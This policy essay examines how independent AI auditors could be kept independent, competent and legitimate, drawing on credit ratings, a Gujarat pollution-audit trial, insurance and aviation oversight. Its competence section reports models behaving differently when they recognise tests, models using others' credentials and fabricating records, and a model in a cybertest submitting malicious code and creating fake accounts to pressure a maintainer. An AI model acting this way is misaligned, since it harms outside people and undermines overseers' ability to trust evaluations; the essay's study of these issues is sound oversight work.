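Licences and reputations did not prevent the best-known failure of this kind, by credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans into securities and paid the agencies to grade them, with AAA as the safest grade. Scholl writes in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that if an analyst thought a bundle did not deserve an AAA, the bank could take its business to a more compliant agency. The government had certified these agencies, as it would certify IVOs. But a strict agency would have lost market share immediately, while penalties took about a decade and were never large enough to threaten an agency's survival.

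Bad forecasting could also explain bad ratings, so the crash alone doesn't prove that the agencies skewed their opinions. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies that help separate these explanations. Griffin and Tang compared two teams inside one agency. The team that monitored existing securities judged them more accurately than the team that dealt with new business, and the gap between the two predicted later downgrades. The agency therefore had better information than it used in its ratings. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

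The second result is worrying for frontier AI. A rating agency has many clients, but an IVO might have only two and could lose half its income if one left.

Auditors sometimes lose business when their reputation suffers. Arthur Andersen lost its clients after Enron, whose accounts it had audited, collapsed. But Scholl notes that governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few remain. Accountants for the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a fine of just $745,000. A supervisor with five licensed IVOs would have the same problem, because revoking one licence would remove a fifth of the market.

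### The Gujarat trial

The strongest evidence on how to reduce the conflict comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Starting in 1996, Gujarat required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollution and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. The safeguards looked good on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its certification.

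In practice, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on all 473 plants that were eligible for audits in and around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly put 233 plants under the new system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four elements:

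- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

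Towards the end, the colleges also rechecked some plants under the old system. Auditors there had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For fine particles in the air, they reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, while the rechecks found that 59% did. The false readings tended to fall just below the limit. Of the auditors' readings, 73% were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the rechecks.

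Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a false pass. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them. Their honesty depended on the terms of the job, so choosing auditors of good character would not have been enough.

The plants' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, almost entirely because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. Those plants faced the greatest risk from an accurate report, since the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for extreme violations. The share of readings within the legal limit did not rise significantly, and part of the measured difference comes from a few exceptionally dirty plants under the old system. The reduction still matters because many audit reforms improve paperwork without changing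 what the audited company does.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four elements as a package, so they could not tell how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. They also argue that the elements depend on one another. If nobody checked the readings, an auditor could take a higher fee without reporting accurately. Rechecks would deter little if plants could still reward lenient auditors by rehiring them.

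*What Does Reputation Buy?* (2013), by the same economists, used the trial to measure the accuracy of 17 auditors whom plants had chosen for themselves. Fifteen under-reported pollution on average, seven of them by a statistically significant amount, but a few were accurate. Accurate auditors seemed to earn more. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of accuracy went with about 12% higher pay, though with so few auditors this could be chance. Their clients also faced fewer costly penalties. The likely explanation is that cleaner plants hired honest auditors to show the regulator they had nothing to hide.

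Reputation therefore kept some honest auditors in business, but it did not make auditors honest in general. In AI, similarly, a careful developer might hire a demanding evaluator and advertise the fact, while a careless one might hire a less demanding evaluator. The public could then tell the two developers apart more easily, but would learn little about what the careless one was doing.

### What carries over to five developers

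Random assignment and central payment would be easy to organize for a handful of AI developers. The supervisor could set a fee for each audit before assigning the auditor. A flat fee would not work, because one developer may have far more models and internal systems than another. Annual reassignment would be wasteful, because an auditor would need time to learn a frontier developer's business. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases.

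The rechecks are harder to transfer to AI. In Gujarat, the colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places with the same equipment, so a large difference from the auditor's readings was good evidence of a bad audit. A second AI auditor could repeat a test, recount the relevant logs or confirm that a committee met. But it could not measure whether a framework makes the risk of catastrophe acceptable, and two honest auditors may disagree about that. Accuracy bonuses have the same limitation, since a supervisor that paid auditors for agreeing with the second auditor might just encourage conventional opinions.

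There would also be far fewer companies and reports to check. If five developers each had two IVO reports a year, rechecking 20% of them would cover only two. A supervisor would learn more by rechecking a few randomly chosen findings from every report. Even then, it would take years to collect enough comparisons to distinguish a biased auditor from an unlucky one. Researchers also couldn't learn much from a randomised trial of different rules on five companies.

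The trial also changed little about who controlled the auditors' information. Auditors could collect their own air and water samples, although plants knew the date of the visit. But an AI auditor depends on the developer for nearly everything it examines. If OpenAI had paid METR through a central fund, METR would still have started with the 285 records that OpenAI selected.

Having few auditors could help in one respect, because each firm in a concentrated market has more reputation to protect. But Duflo and colleagues observe that even very concentrated American markets had failed to keep reports reliable without public oversight. The shortage of qualified AI auditors also makes random assignment harder, since only one or two teams may be able to do a particular job.

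### A model of regulatory markets

How a government pays private regulators can matter as much as whether it pays them. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) compares payment schemes using a mathematical model of Hadfield and Clark's proposal.

The model has a government, 50 private regulators and 50 AI companies. Each regulator decides whether to invest in good methods. In the main example, investing costs 1 unit and gives the regulator a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company, while a regulator that does not invest catches nobody. The companies observe this choice and then decide how to behave. Some are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others are safe only when they face a high-quality regulator. An unsafe company develops its product faster and is more likely to win the market, but it risks a disaster.

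The government can pay every regulator a flat sum, pay a bounty for each unsafe company caught, or pay every regulator but take the money back from any that missed an unsafe company. Bova and colleagues call the third option a vigilant incentive. The table gives a regulator's profit when the payment is 1.2 units and the companies are safe only under high-quality regulation.

| Payment | Profit from high quality | Profit from low quality | Better choice for the regulator |
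|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 | 1.2 | Low quality |
| Bounty | 0 − 1 = −1, because the companies behave and there is nobody to catch | 0, because the regulator catches nobody | Low quality |
| Vigilant | 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 | 0, because the government takes the payment back | High quality |

The bounty fails because a good regulator deters the behaviour that would have earned it money. Bova and colleagues then simulated what happens when regulators and companies copy their more successful peers. Under the bounty, regulators stopped investing and companies behaved as if there were no regulation. Under the vigilant incentive, many regulators invested and more companies became safe, though not all did. Very large payments or very high detection rates also discouraged companies from taking risks that were worthwhile for society.

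This supports the FRONTIER Act's similar rule that an IVO can lose its licence for missing a danger. But in the table, the government always finds out when a regulator has missed something. If it sometimes didn't, a low-quality regulator would sometimes keep its 1.2 units, and high quality would pay better only if the government discovered more than 83% of the failures (1 ÷ 1.2). A government that discovered 20% of them would have to pay more than five times the cost of good methods. Bova and colleagues also stress that the scheme needs a government able to monitor the AI industry.

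The model is less useful for judging Weil's argument, because it matches companies with regulators instead of letting companies shop for a lenient one. It shows how a government could make rigour profitable for a regulator that already has a client, but not that rigorous regulators would win clients.

### Assignment, pooled funds, rotation and cooling-off

Most of the proposed remedies deal with only one or two of the four parts of independence.

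| Remedy | Money | Choice | Careers | Control of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The supervisor assigns the auditor | Partly, as the auditor need not win the client's favour to be rehired | Yes | No | No |
| Developers pay into a common fund | Yes | No | No | No |
| Developers must change auditors periodically | Partly, as no client is permanent | Partly, as the developer picks the next one | No | No |
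| Staff must wait before changing sides | No | No | Yes | No |
| A clearinghouse collects fees and assigns auditors | Yes, while developers keep paying | Yes | Only through its accreditation rules | Only through its accreditation rules |
| Developers must buy insurance, and the insurer commissions the assessment | Yes, for losses the insurer would have to pay | Partly, as the developer picks the insurer | No | Partly, as the insurer can refuse cover without access |

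Assigning auditors to developers answers Weil's objection most directly, because a developer can't shop for an auditor if it doesn't choose one. It also gives power to whoever assigns them. A supervisor under political pressure could send its weakest auditor to a favoured company and its harshest to a critic of the government. Random selection from a list of qualified auditors would limit this abuse, provided the developer could object only to a specific conflict of interest or security risk.

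If auditors are paid from a common fund, no developer pays directly for the report on itself. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that companies and governments should pool money for evaluators, an idea that Anthropic has endorsed. A plan published by Tech Policy Press would have an independent non-profit run such a fund, partly to avoid antitrust problems when competitors pool their money. The fund would set minimum criteria for assessors, such as a record of attacking models to find weaknesses and good security of their own. An earlier AI Safety Fund had the same structure, with the Meridian Institute as its independent manager. But if developers still choose their auditors, lenient auditors will continue to get the work, even though the fund pays them.

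Rotating auditors has a poor record on its own. Gujarat's three-year limit did not stop false reporting, presumably because a plant that had to replace one lenient auditor could choose another. Three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of compulsory rotation for company auditors, according to Duflo and colleagues, but Congress left it out of the 2002 law that reformed auditing. Rotation also loses knowledge, since METR spent part of its six days at OpenAI learning which records to ask for, and a new auditor would have to repeat much of that work. Rotation would be more useful if a supervisor chose the new auditor, who would then have a reason to look for what the previous one missed.

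Cooling-off periods make people wait before moving between a company and its auditor. California kept one for auditors who used to work for the company but dropped the one for auditors who join it afterwards. The dropped rule may be the more important one. A former employee may feel loyal to old colleagues, but an auditor who hopes for a job at the company has a reason to please it during the audit. A one-year wait would weaken that incentive without removing it, and a longer one would discourage experts from becoming auditors.

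The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes combining several of these remedies. Congress would create a federal clearinghouse to accredit auditors, collect fees from developers and assign an auditor to each audit. The Gujarat trial also used central payment and third-party assignment. The proposal is much stronger than a fund alone, but the fees would be voluntary, so a company that expected a bad report could stay out and one that had just received one might leave. A compulsory charge would fix this and would not be unusual, since Illinois and New York already plan to recover their oversight costs from developers.

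The Federation favours private auditors partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and less expert, exposing them to more partisan influence. By the same reasoning, a federal clearinghouse could come under that influence too. Congress could reduce the risk by requiring the clearinghouse to publish its method for assigning auditors and its reason for every exception.

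### Making the insurer choose the assessor

Weil would replace the paid auditor with an insurer that loses money when the assessment is wrong. Developers would have to buy liability insurance, and the insurer would assess the risk itself or hire an evaluator. The evaluator's client would then want an accurate answer, because an insurer that underestimated the risk would pay more in claims than it had planned for, and one that overestimated it would lose the customer to a competitor. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims, which it already knows how to do.

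The main precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which began in 1894 as the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, with backing from fire insurers. Electricity was new, and the insurers paid when faulty wiring burned down a building, so they needed tests they could trust. Manufacturers now pay for the testing themselves, which looks like the conflict IVOs would have. Weil argues that the arrangement still works because people who buy a kettle are usually the ones it could burn, so they want a reliable safety mark, and manufacturers need one to attract them. The victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have bought anything from the developer, so customers would put much less pressure on it to hire a strict assessor.

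Insurance for AI exists on a small scale. The reinsurer Munich Re has covered the performance of AI models since 2018, and underwriters at Lloyd's cover losses from chatbot errors. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company links its AIUC-1 certificate to insurance. It issues the certificate and runs the technical tests itself, repeating them every quarter. A separate firm gathers the audit evidence, and Schellman was the first authorized to do so (Schellman, 2026). Because the company also earns money by selling certificates, it has a financial reason to be honest only if insurance claims would cost it more than losing a customer.

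Freedman and Hadfield argue that independent verification has to come before insurance, because insurers cannot yet cover catastrophic AI risk without a trusted outside assessment on which to base a price. Weil replies that insurers have often started covering risks without a record of losses. They covered satellite launches before there was a history of satellite losses, and they formed pools to cover nuclear reactors under a law passed in 1957. An insurer needs only a price at which it is willing to offer coverage, and it can charge more when a developer is hard to assess. The two views are partly compatible, because an insurer could create the demand for verification by commissioning it.

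Extreme losses are a more serious problem, and Weil concedes that insurance alone can't solve it. Suppose an insurer could pay at most $10 billion, and a developer's model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe that costs $16 trillion, roughly the estimated cost of COVID-19 to the United States. Society's expected loss is $16 billion a year, but the insurer's is only $10 million, because it goes bankrupt after paying $10 billion and bears none of the rest. Competition would push the premium for this risk towards $10 million plus expenses.

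The gap also affects which precautions the insurer would demand. A safeguard that cost $100 million a year and halved the risk would save society an expected $8 billion but save the insurer only $5 million. The insurer would have no financial reason to insist on it, or to pay for an expensive assessment of whether it worked. For this risk, the insurer would be in much the same position as an auditor hired by the developer.

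Weil proposes several ways to narrow the gap. Insurers would have to disclose their risk assessments and would be liable for false ones. All frontier developers could share the cost of a catastrophe that one of them caused, as owners of American nuclear reactors do, which would give each a stake in its rivals' safety. The government could cover part of the largest losses, as it does for terrorism. Courts could award punitive damages after a near miss, based on the catastrophe that nearly happened. Shared liability would make more money available to pay a judgment, but the developers' value could collapse in the same disaster. Punitive damages for near misses seem more promising because the company would still exist to pay them, although a court would have to estimate how close the company had come to disaster.

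Weil also expects many precautions against ordinary losses to reduce extreme ones. An insurer worried about claims from a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would press a developer to contain and monitor its agents. This overlap is real for security and containment but weaker for biological weapons, where a model could go years without causing a claim and an insurer would have little reason to pay for difficult laboratory trials. For assessments of biological weapons risk, a supervisor would still have to choose the assessor and fund the work through a compulsory charge on developers.

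## Competence: can auditors and their supervisors judge safety?

Even if a supervisor chose and paid for every assessment, it could still hire an auditor who gave the wrong answer. An assessment of biological risk is useful only if a valid way to measure the risk exists, the auditor can apply it, and the supervisor can tell a good audit from a bad one. These conditions can fail separately. Training more auditors does little good if nobody has a valid method, and even when one exists, the supervisor may license people who cannot use it.

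### Tests that models outgrow

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network intended as its hardest hacking test. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its attempts. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

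When a model succeeds on every attempt, the test shows the minimum it can do, but not how much more capable it is. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI called its results "a floor, not a ceiling". The simulated company also had no security staff trying to stop the attack, so the test doesn't show that the model could break into a company that did. An auditor could use Zero Energy to conclude that Astra had passed a low threshold in a safety framework, but would need a harder test to conclude that Astra was still below a high one.

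METR has the same difficulty in measuring how well AI can do software and research work. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the length of task a model can complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months. METR had to add harder tasks because the old ones were becoming too easy for the best models, and on the new set public models reach up to 27 hours.

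Harder tasks are expensive to add to a benchmark because specialists have to attempt them to establish how long they take a person. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours and could easily cost over $1 million. If the length of task that models can handle kept doubling at its current rate, it would be ten times as long a year later. Repeating the exercise with 50 tasks of 320 hours each would cost about $10 million at the same hourly rate. Each attempt would take a specialist eight working weeks, and in that time the length of task that models can handle would grow by another 40%.

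The trend is easier to measure than a model's exact position on it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. But a systematic error in the human times could make a model's measured limit wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that applied to the 27-hour figure, the true value could be from 12 to 62 hours. A factor of 2.3 equals a little over four months of progress at the current rate, so a model that seems four months short of a threshold may already have reached it.

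Better access doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez explains that Anthropic's threshold is the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. That range spans the threshold, even though few outsiders have ever seen as much of a developer's evidence as METR did.

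### Models that recognize a test

A test that is hard enough can still mislead if the model recognizes it as a test and behaves differently as a result. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) warns that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

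An auditor can no longer assume that a model's behaviour in a test is a fair sample of its ordinary behaviour, and needs separate evidence of how far the two differ. The model may not have misbehaved, or even changed its behaviour, in those 96% of runs, just as a learner driver who knows the examiner is in the car may drive the same way afterwards.

OpenAI has some evidence of this kind from comparing six models' results on a test of whether agents respect warnings with their behaviour in similar situations during real coding work. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the models mentioned being in a test in 57% to 84% of test cases and 5% to 24% of real ones. Unexpectedly, all six respected warnings less often in the test, by between 10 and 37 percentage points. Many seem to have misunderstood the test's purpose. Attempts in which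 the model correctly guessed that the test was about warnings succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 23% when it took the test to be about resisting malicious instructions.

The test cases were only approximately matched to real cases, and six models is a small sample. Still, an auditor who took these scores at face value would have thought the models less safe than they were, and one who marked the models down further for recognizing the test would have made the error worse. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that the models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use. The test was therefore useful for comparing models, even though it gave the wrong failure rate. It would help a supervisor who wanted to know which developer's model was safest, but not an auditor who had to decide whether a model's failure rate was below a fixed limit.

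Anthropic looks for the same problem by examining what happens inside its models. It found that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this affect a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. This is a narrower measure than AISI's 96%, so the two figures don't conflict. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much. The complaint is fair, because an auditor can't correct a score without knowing the direction of the error.

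Auditors can rely less on artificial tests by studying records of real use, which requires at least the access of an AAL-2 audit. But OpenAI points out that rare failures may take a long time to appear in those records and that its monitors can miss misbehaviour. It also warns that a test environment realistic enough for one generation of models may not be realistic enough for the next. Auditors would therefore have to recheck, with each new generation, that a test still predicts real behaviour.

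### Where the methods are firmer

These problems affect some parts of an audit much more than others.

| Question | How an auditor can answer it | Strength of the method |
|---|---|---|
| Did the safety committee see the test results before the release? | Compare minutes, messages and interviews | Strong, and familiar from other kinds of audit |
| Did the developer run the tests it reported? | Read the logs and repeat a sample | Fairly strong |
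| Who can reach the model's weights? | Review access records, search for unregistered copies and attempt a break-in | Fairly strong, but the answer goes out of date |
| Can the model do a particular dangerous task? | Try to get it to do the task | Strong if the attempt succeeds, weak if it fails |
| Will the model behave safely in real use? | Combine tests, records of use and study of the model's internal activity | Weak |

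Security methods are mature, but attackers now have better tools. Engadget reports that after the Zero Energy result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated. An auditor who tried to break into a system in 2025 could have used sound methods and still reached a conclusion that no longer holds.

Khan notes that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or progress towards self-improving AI, two of the four main risks in OpenAI's proposal for a federal law. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy likewise find no settled science of assessing frontier AI in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations. They would certify a developer's processes and its continuous monitoring instead of one model at one moment, and say that early evaluations carry only provisional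 confidence.

Asking auditors to certify a developer's processes would direct them towards work they can do well, but they should state prominently in their reports that they have not certified the model.

### The auditors

The field is small. METR, one of its best-known organisations, had about 30 people in April 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. If METR assigned six people to each of five developers, as it did for Anthropic, it would need roughly its whole staff and have nobody left to design new tests. Nguyen and colleagues consider people who can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way the scarcest resource, and observe that no institution, public or private, has yet done this work at scale.

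Some leading auditors used to work at frontier developers. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Miles Brundage, who founded AVERI, both worked at OpenAI. Such experience can create a conflict of interest, but it also gives auditors a better idea of which records to ask for.

Accountants must pass examinations and answer to a professional body, and they can lose their licences, but frontier auditors have no equivalent system. In June 2026, Khan listed certified assessors among the things OpenAI's proposal relied on that did not yet exist. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and a separate endorsement for each specialty, so that an organisation might qualify to audit security but not biology. Separate endorsements make sense because audit methods are much stronger in some specialties than in others. An accreditor could examine candidates on security and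 record-keeping now, but would struggle to write an examination on loss of control.

Nguyen and colleagues want evaluation to become a profession with stable careers. They suggest paying for students' education in return for public service, as American intelligence agencies do to compete with private salaries. They also want developers to lend technical staff to help build shared testing tools. Scholarships are a sensible investment, but a student who began a doctorate next autumn would probably still be studying when the first Illinois audits start in 2028. Borrowed staff would be available sooner, but they would be helping to build tools used to test their own employers.

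AI could make up for part of the shortage of experts. METR used a model to read most of the records from the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI gives AI agents large amounts of computing power to search for ways its models misbehave. These searches have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating records. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For now, AI can do much of the reading and searching but not the test design, which is where the field most needs experts.

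Auditors also need to run dangerous tests safely. Anthropic found four incidents in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Unlike a financial auditor's mistake, an AI evaluator's may expose strangers to an attack, not just produce a bad report. An accreditor should therefore examine an organisation's test environment as well as its scientific skill.

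### The regress argument

A supervisor has to judge the auditors' work, and someone has to judge whether the supervisor can. Weil's case against licensing private auditors rests partly on this difficulty. Set out in full, the argument has three premises:

1. To tell a good audit from a bad one, a supervisor needs the same expertise as the auditors.
2. A state with that expertise could audit the developers itself.
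3. A state that could audit the developers itself has no need for private auditors.

If all three are true, a state either cannot supervise private auditors or does not need them.

Premise 1 is false for much of a supervisor's work. An official can compare an auditor's files with its plan, or give two auditors the same records and ask why their conclusions differ. An official can also test auditors by planting a fault for them to find. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to identify it. Three succeeded, and the fourth had no access to the model's weights or training data. Whoever plants a fault already knows the answer, so they can grade the auditors without being as skilled as they are. However, success shows only that an auditor can find faults of that kind.

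Checking a sample saves work too. Suppose an audit report contains 100 findings, of which ten are wrong. A supervisor who rechecks 20 at random has about a 90% chance of catching at least one error. If only one finding is wrong, the chance falls to 20%, and that error might concern a risk as serious as biological weapons. Sampling is therefore much better at exposing a careless auditor than at catching a good auditor's single serious mistake. It also can't reveal questions the auditor never asked.

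Sampling reduces the amount of work but not always the skill each check requires. Almost any trained inspector can confirm that a committee met, but only someone who could run a trial of novices in a biology laboratory can judge whether the auditor ran one well. Premise 1 is therefore mostly false for compliance audits but mostly true for adequacy assessments, such as those IVOs would do under the FRONTIER Act.

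Premise 2 does not account for staff time. Five virologists could advise a supervisor on every auditor's biology tests without having time to run the tests themselves. This objection defeats the argument in most industries, because the state could never hire enough people to do all the auditing. It is weaker for frontier AI, which has only about five leading developers. A state with enough experts to check several demanding assessments a year might not need many more to do some of them itself.

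Premise 3 is the easiest to reject. A state may want private auditors so that no single agency holds all the power, or because a second reviewer may notice what the first missed. The regress argument therefore works against a supervisor staffed only by administrators but not against one with a modest number of experts, a difference that accounting and aviation illustrate.

### Inspecting the accountants

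The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects audit firms by reviewing parts of a sample of their audits. Its inspectors choose many of these audits because they look risky. Each year, the board inspects the firms that audit more than 100 public companies, and it inspects smaller firms at least once every three years.

In 34% of the audits they reviewed in 2021, the inspectors concluded that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The rate rose to 40% in 2022 and 46% in 2023, then fell to 39% in 2024. At the four largest firms, the rate fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024. An audit with too little evidence can still reach the right conclusion. The rates probably also overstate the problem across all audits, because the board looks for risky ones to inspect.

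This is good evidence that a supervisor can judge experts by checking a sample. But many of the inspectors are experienced auditors, and the board's budget for 2025 was about $400 million. The inspectors also have detailed standards for what counts as sufficient evidence, and an inspector of AI audits would lack such standards. Even so, the board's inspectors still find poor work more than 20 years after Congress created it.

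Sampling also works only if auditors can't predict the sample. Between 2015 and 2017, current and former board employees helped people at the accounting firm KPMG obtain confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG used the lists to improve its files before the inspectors arrived, and paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. A supervisor of AI auditors would have only a handful of audits to choose from, so an auditor could easily guess that an inspection was coming. It would be more practical for the supervisor to keep secret which findings it would recheck until the auditor had submitted its files.

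### The 737 MAX

According to Khan, in June 2026 Anthropic proposed a testing regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. The FAA has long had this kind of power over aircraft, but it still approved the Boeing 737 MAX after delegating most of the certification work to Boeing.

In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose of the aircraft down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. In an early safety assessment, Boeing said MCAS could move part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, but key FAA certification engineers did not know about the change. A panel of aviation authorities from several countries concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for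 certifying it were adequate.

About 1,500 Boeing employees did certification work on the FAA's behalf, while the FAA office that oversaw them had a few dozen people. A small expert staff can supervise a much larger one, as the accounting board does, but only if it knows which work to check. The FAA had to decide which parts of the aircraft it would check itself, and MCAS became more dangerous after the FAA had judged it fairly routine. AI developers change their models far more often than Boeing changes an aircraft, so a supervisor of AI auditors could easily make the same mistake of relying on an outdated judgment.

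The people checking the 737 MAX worked for its manufacturer, while an IVO would be a separate organisation, so the case is better evidence about supervisors than about auditors. It suggests that a supervisor should do some of the technical work itself, for example by assessing one developer's biology safeguards each year and comparing its findings with the private auditor's. This would keep the supervisor's staff in practice and help them recognise when a routine matter had become dangerous.

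### What the government institutes can do now

The British institute, AISI, is the stronger candidate for such work. It describes itself as the world's largest government team for AI safety and security research. In 2025, it had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year, less than a quarter of the accounting board's budget. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers research on more than 30 frontier systems over two years, or roughly 15 a year. Five developers might produce 30 models a year. To review them all, AISI would have to double its pace, even if all its earlier studies had been full assessments.

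AISI's own testing has also gone wrong. In a cybersecurity test of Claude Mythos 5, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had given the model internet access, as was its standard practice at the time. Nobody was harmed, but in the worst case the model submitted malicious code to an outside software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it, as AISI (2026) disclosed.

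AISI identified the incident in July and published a report on 4 August. It no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests, and it has improved its security and monitoring. That is a good response. But the incident happened even though AISI has more experience of this work than almost any other government body, so a newly created supervisor should expect to make mistakes too.

The American institute, CAISI, has had less money. Congress allowed its predecessor up to $10 million for 2024. The draft Great American AI Act would authorize ten times as much each year, but Congress would still have to provide the money. Khan notes that OpenAI's proposal would have CAISI develop the missing test methods with the companies it measures. This might be the quickest way for CAISI to gain expertise, but the companies would help decide what counts as a good test of their own models.

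The FRONTIER Act would add to the demand for the same people, because the Under Secretary would need experts to judge IVOs' plans. CAISI would be an obvious place to find them, but any staff who switched to licensing auditors would no longer be available to test models.

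## Legitimacy: by what right private bodies make public rules

An IVO could be independent of the developer and competent to measure the risk, but still have no obvious right to decide how much risk other people should live with.

### Legality and legitimacy

A decision is legal if the law gave someone the power to make it, and legitimate if people have good reason to accept it even when they would have decided differently. Amateur chess players follow the rules of the international chess federation, although it has no legal power over them. Conversely, a legislature could lawfully hand a decision to a committee that nobody has reason to trust.

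The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished legitimacy based on the participation of the people affected from legitimacy based on good results. Vivien Schmidt later added a third source, the fairness of the procedure. All three are hard for an IVO to achieve. Suppose Tarn's IVO accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that Tarn's model will help someone start an epidemic that kills a million people. A nurse in Manila who has never used the model is among the people at risk.

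The nurse in Manila did not take part in the decision. Tarn chose the IVO, and she can't vote for the Congress that wrote the test of acceptable risk. An American nurse could at least vote, but the IVO would still estimate the probability and do much of the weighing. Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats on an American standards body for allied governments and public interest groups. That might give the nurse in Manila an indirect voice, if her government got a seat.

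A fair procedure could give people a reason to accept a decision they had no part in. The IVO would have to publish its criteria and reasons and answer objections, and someone independent would need the power to overturn its conclusion. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, those people could read a redacted report, but only certain officials could ask for a review of the redactions.

Airlines earn trust through good results, since millions of flights land safely. But if an IVO estimates a 1% risk of an epidemic over ten years, there is a 99% chance of no epidemic in that time if it is right, and still a 95% chance if the true risk is five times higher. An IVO could therefore be badly wrong for a decade without anyone being able to tell from the results, so its claim to legitimacy has to rest mostly on participation and procedure.

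### From coal to horseracing

Since the 1930s, American courts have considered the narrower question of how much public power the government may give to a private body. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers and their miners negotiate wages and hours that would also bind smaller producers. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) explains that the Court objected to businesses regulating their own competitors. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, the Court upheld a revised scheme in which boards of producers could propose minimum prices, but a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.

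The resulting rule, the private nondelegation doctrine, lets a private body help to govern only if it is subordinate to a public agency that supervises it. The Court applied the rule again in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), which concerned a levy on telephone companies. A non-profit company makes the financial projections behind the levy, and the Federal Communications Commission appoints the company's board, approves its budget and sets the levy. The challengers complained that the commission merely rubber-stamped the company's work, but the Court found it enough that the company's recommendations could not take effect without the commission's agreement, "regardless of how freely given".

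An official who signs every recommendation unread might therefore satisfy the Constitution without protecting the nurse. Khan similarly argues of OpenAI's proposals that merely ratifying private companies' drafts would not meet the spirit of a democratic process.

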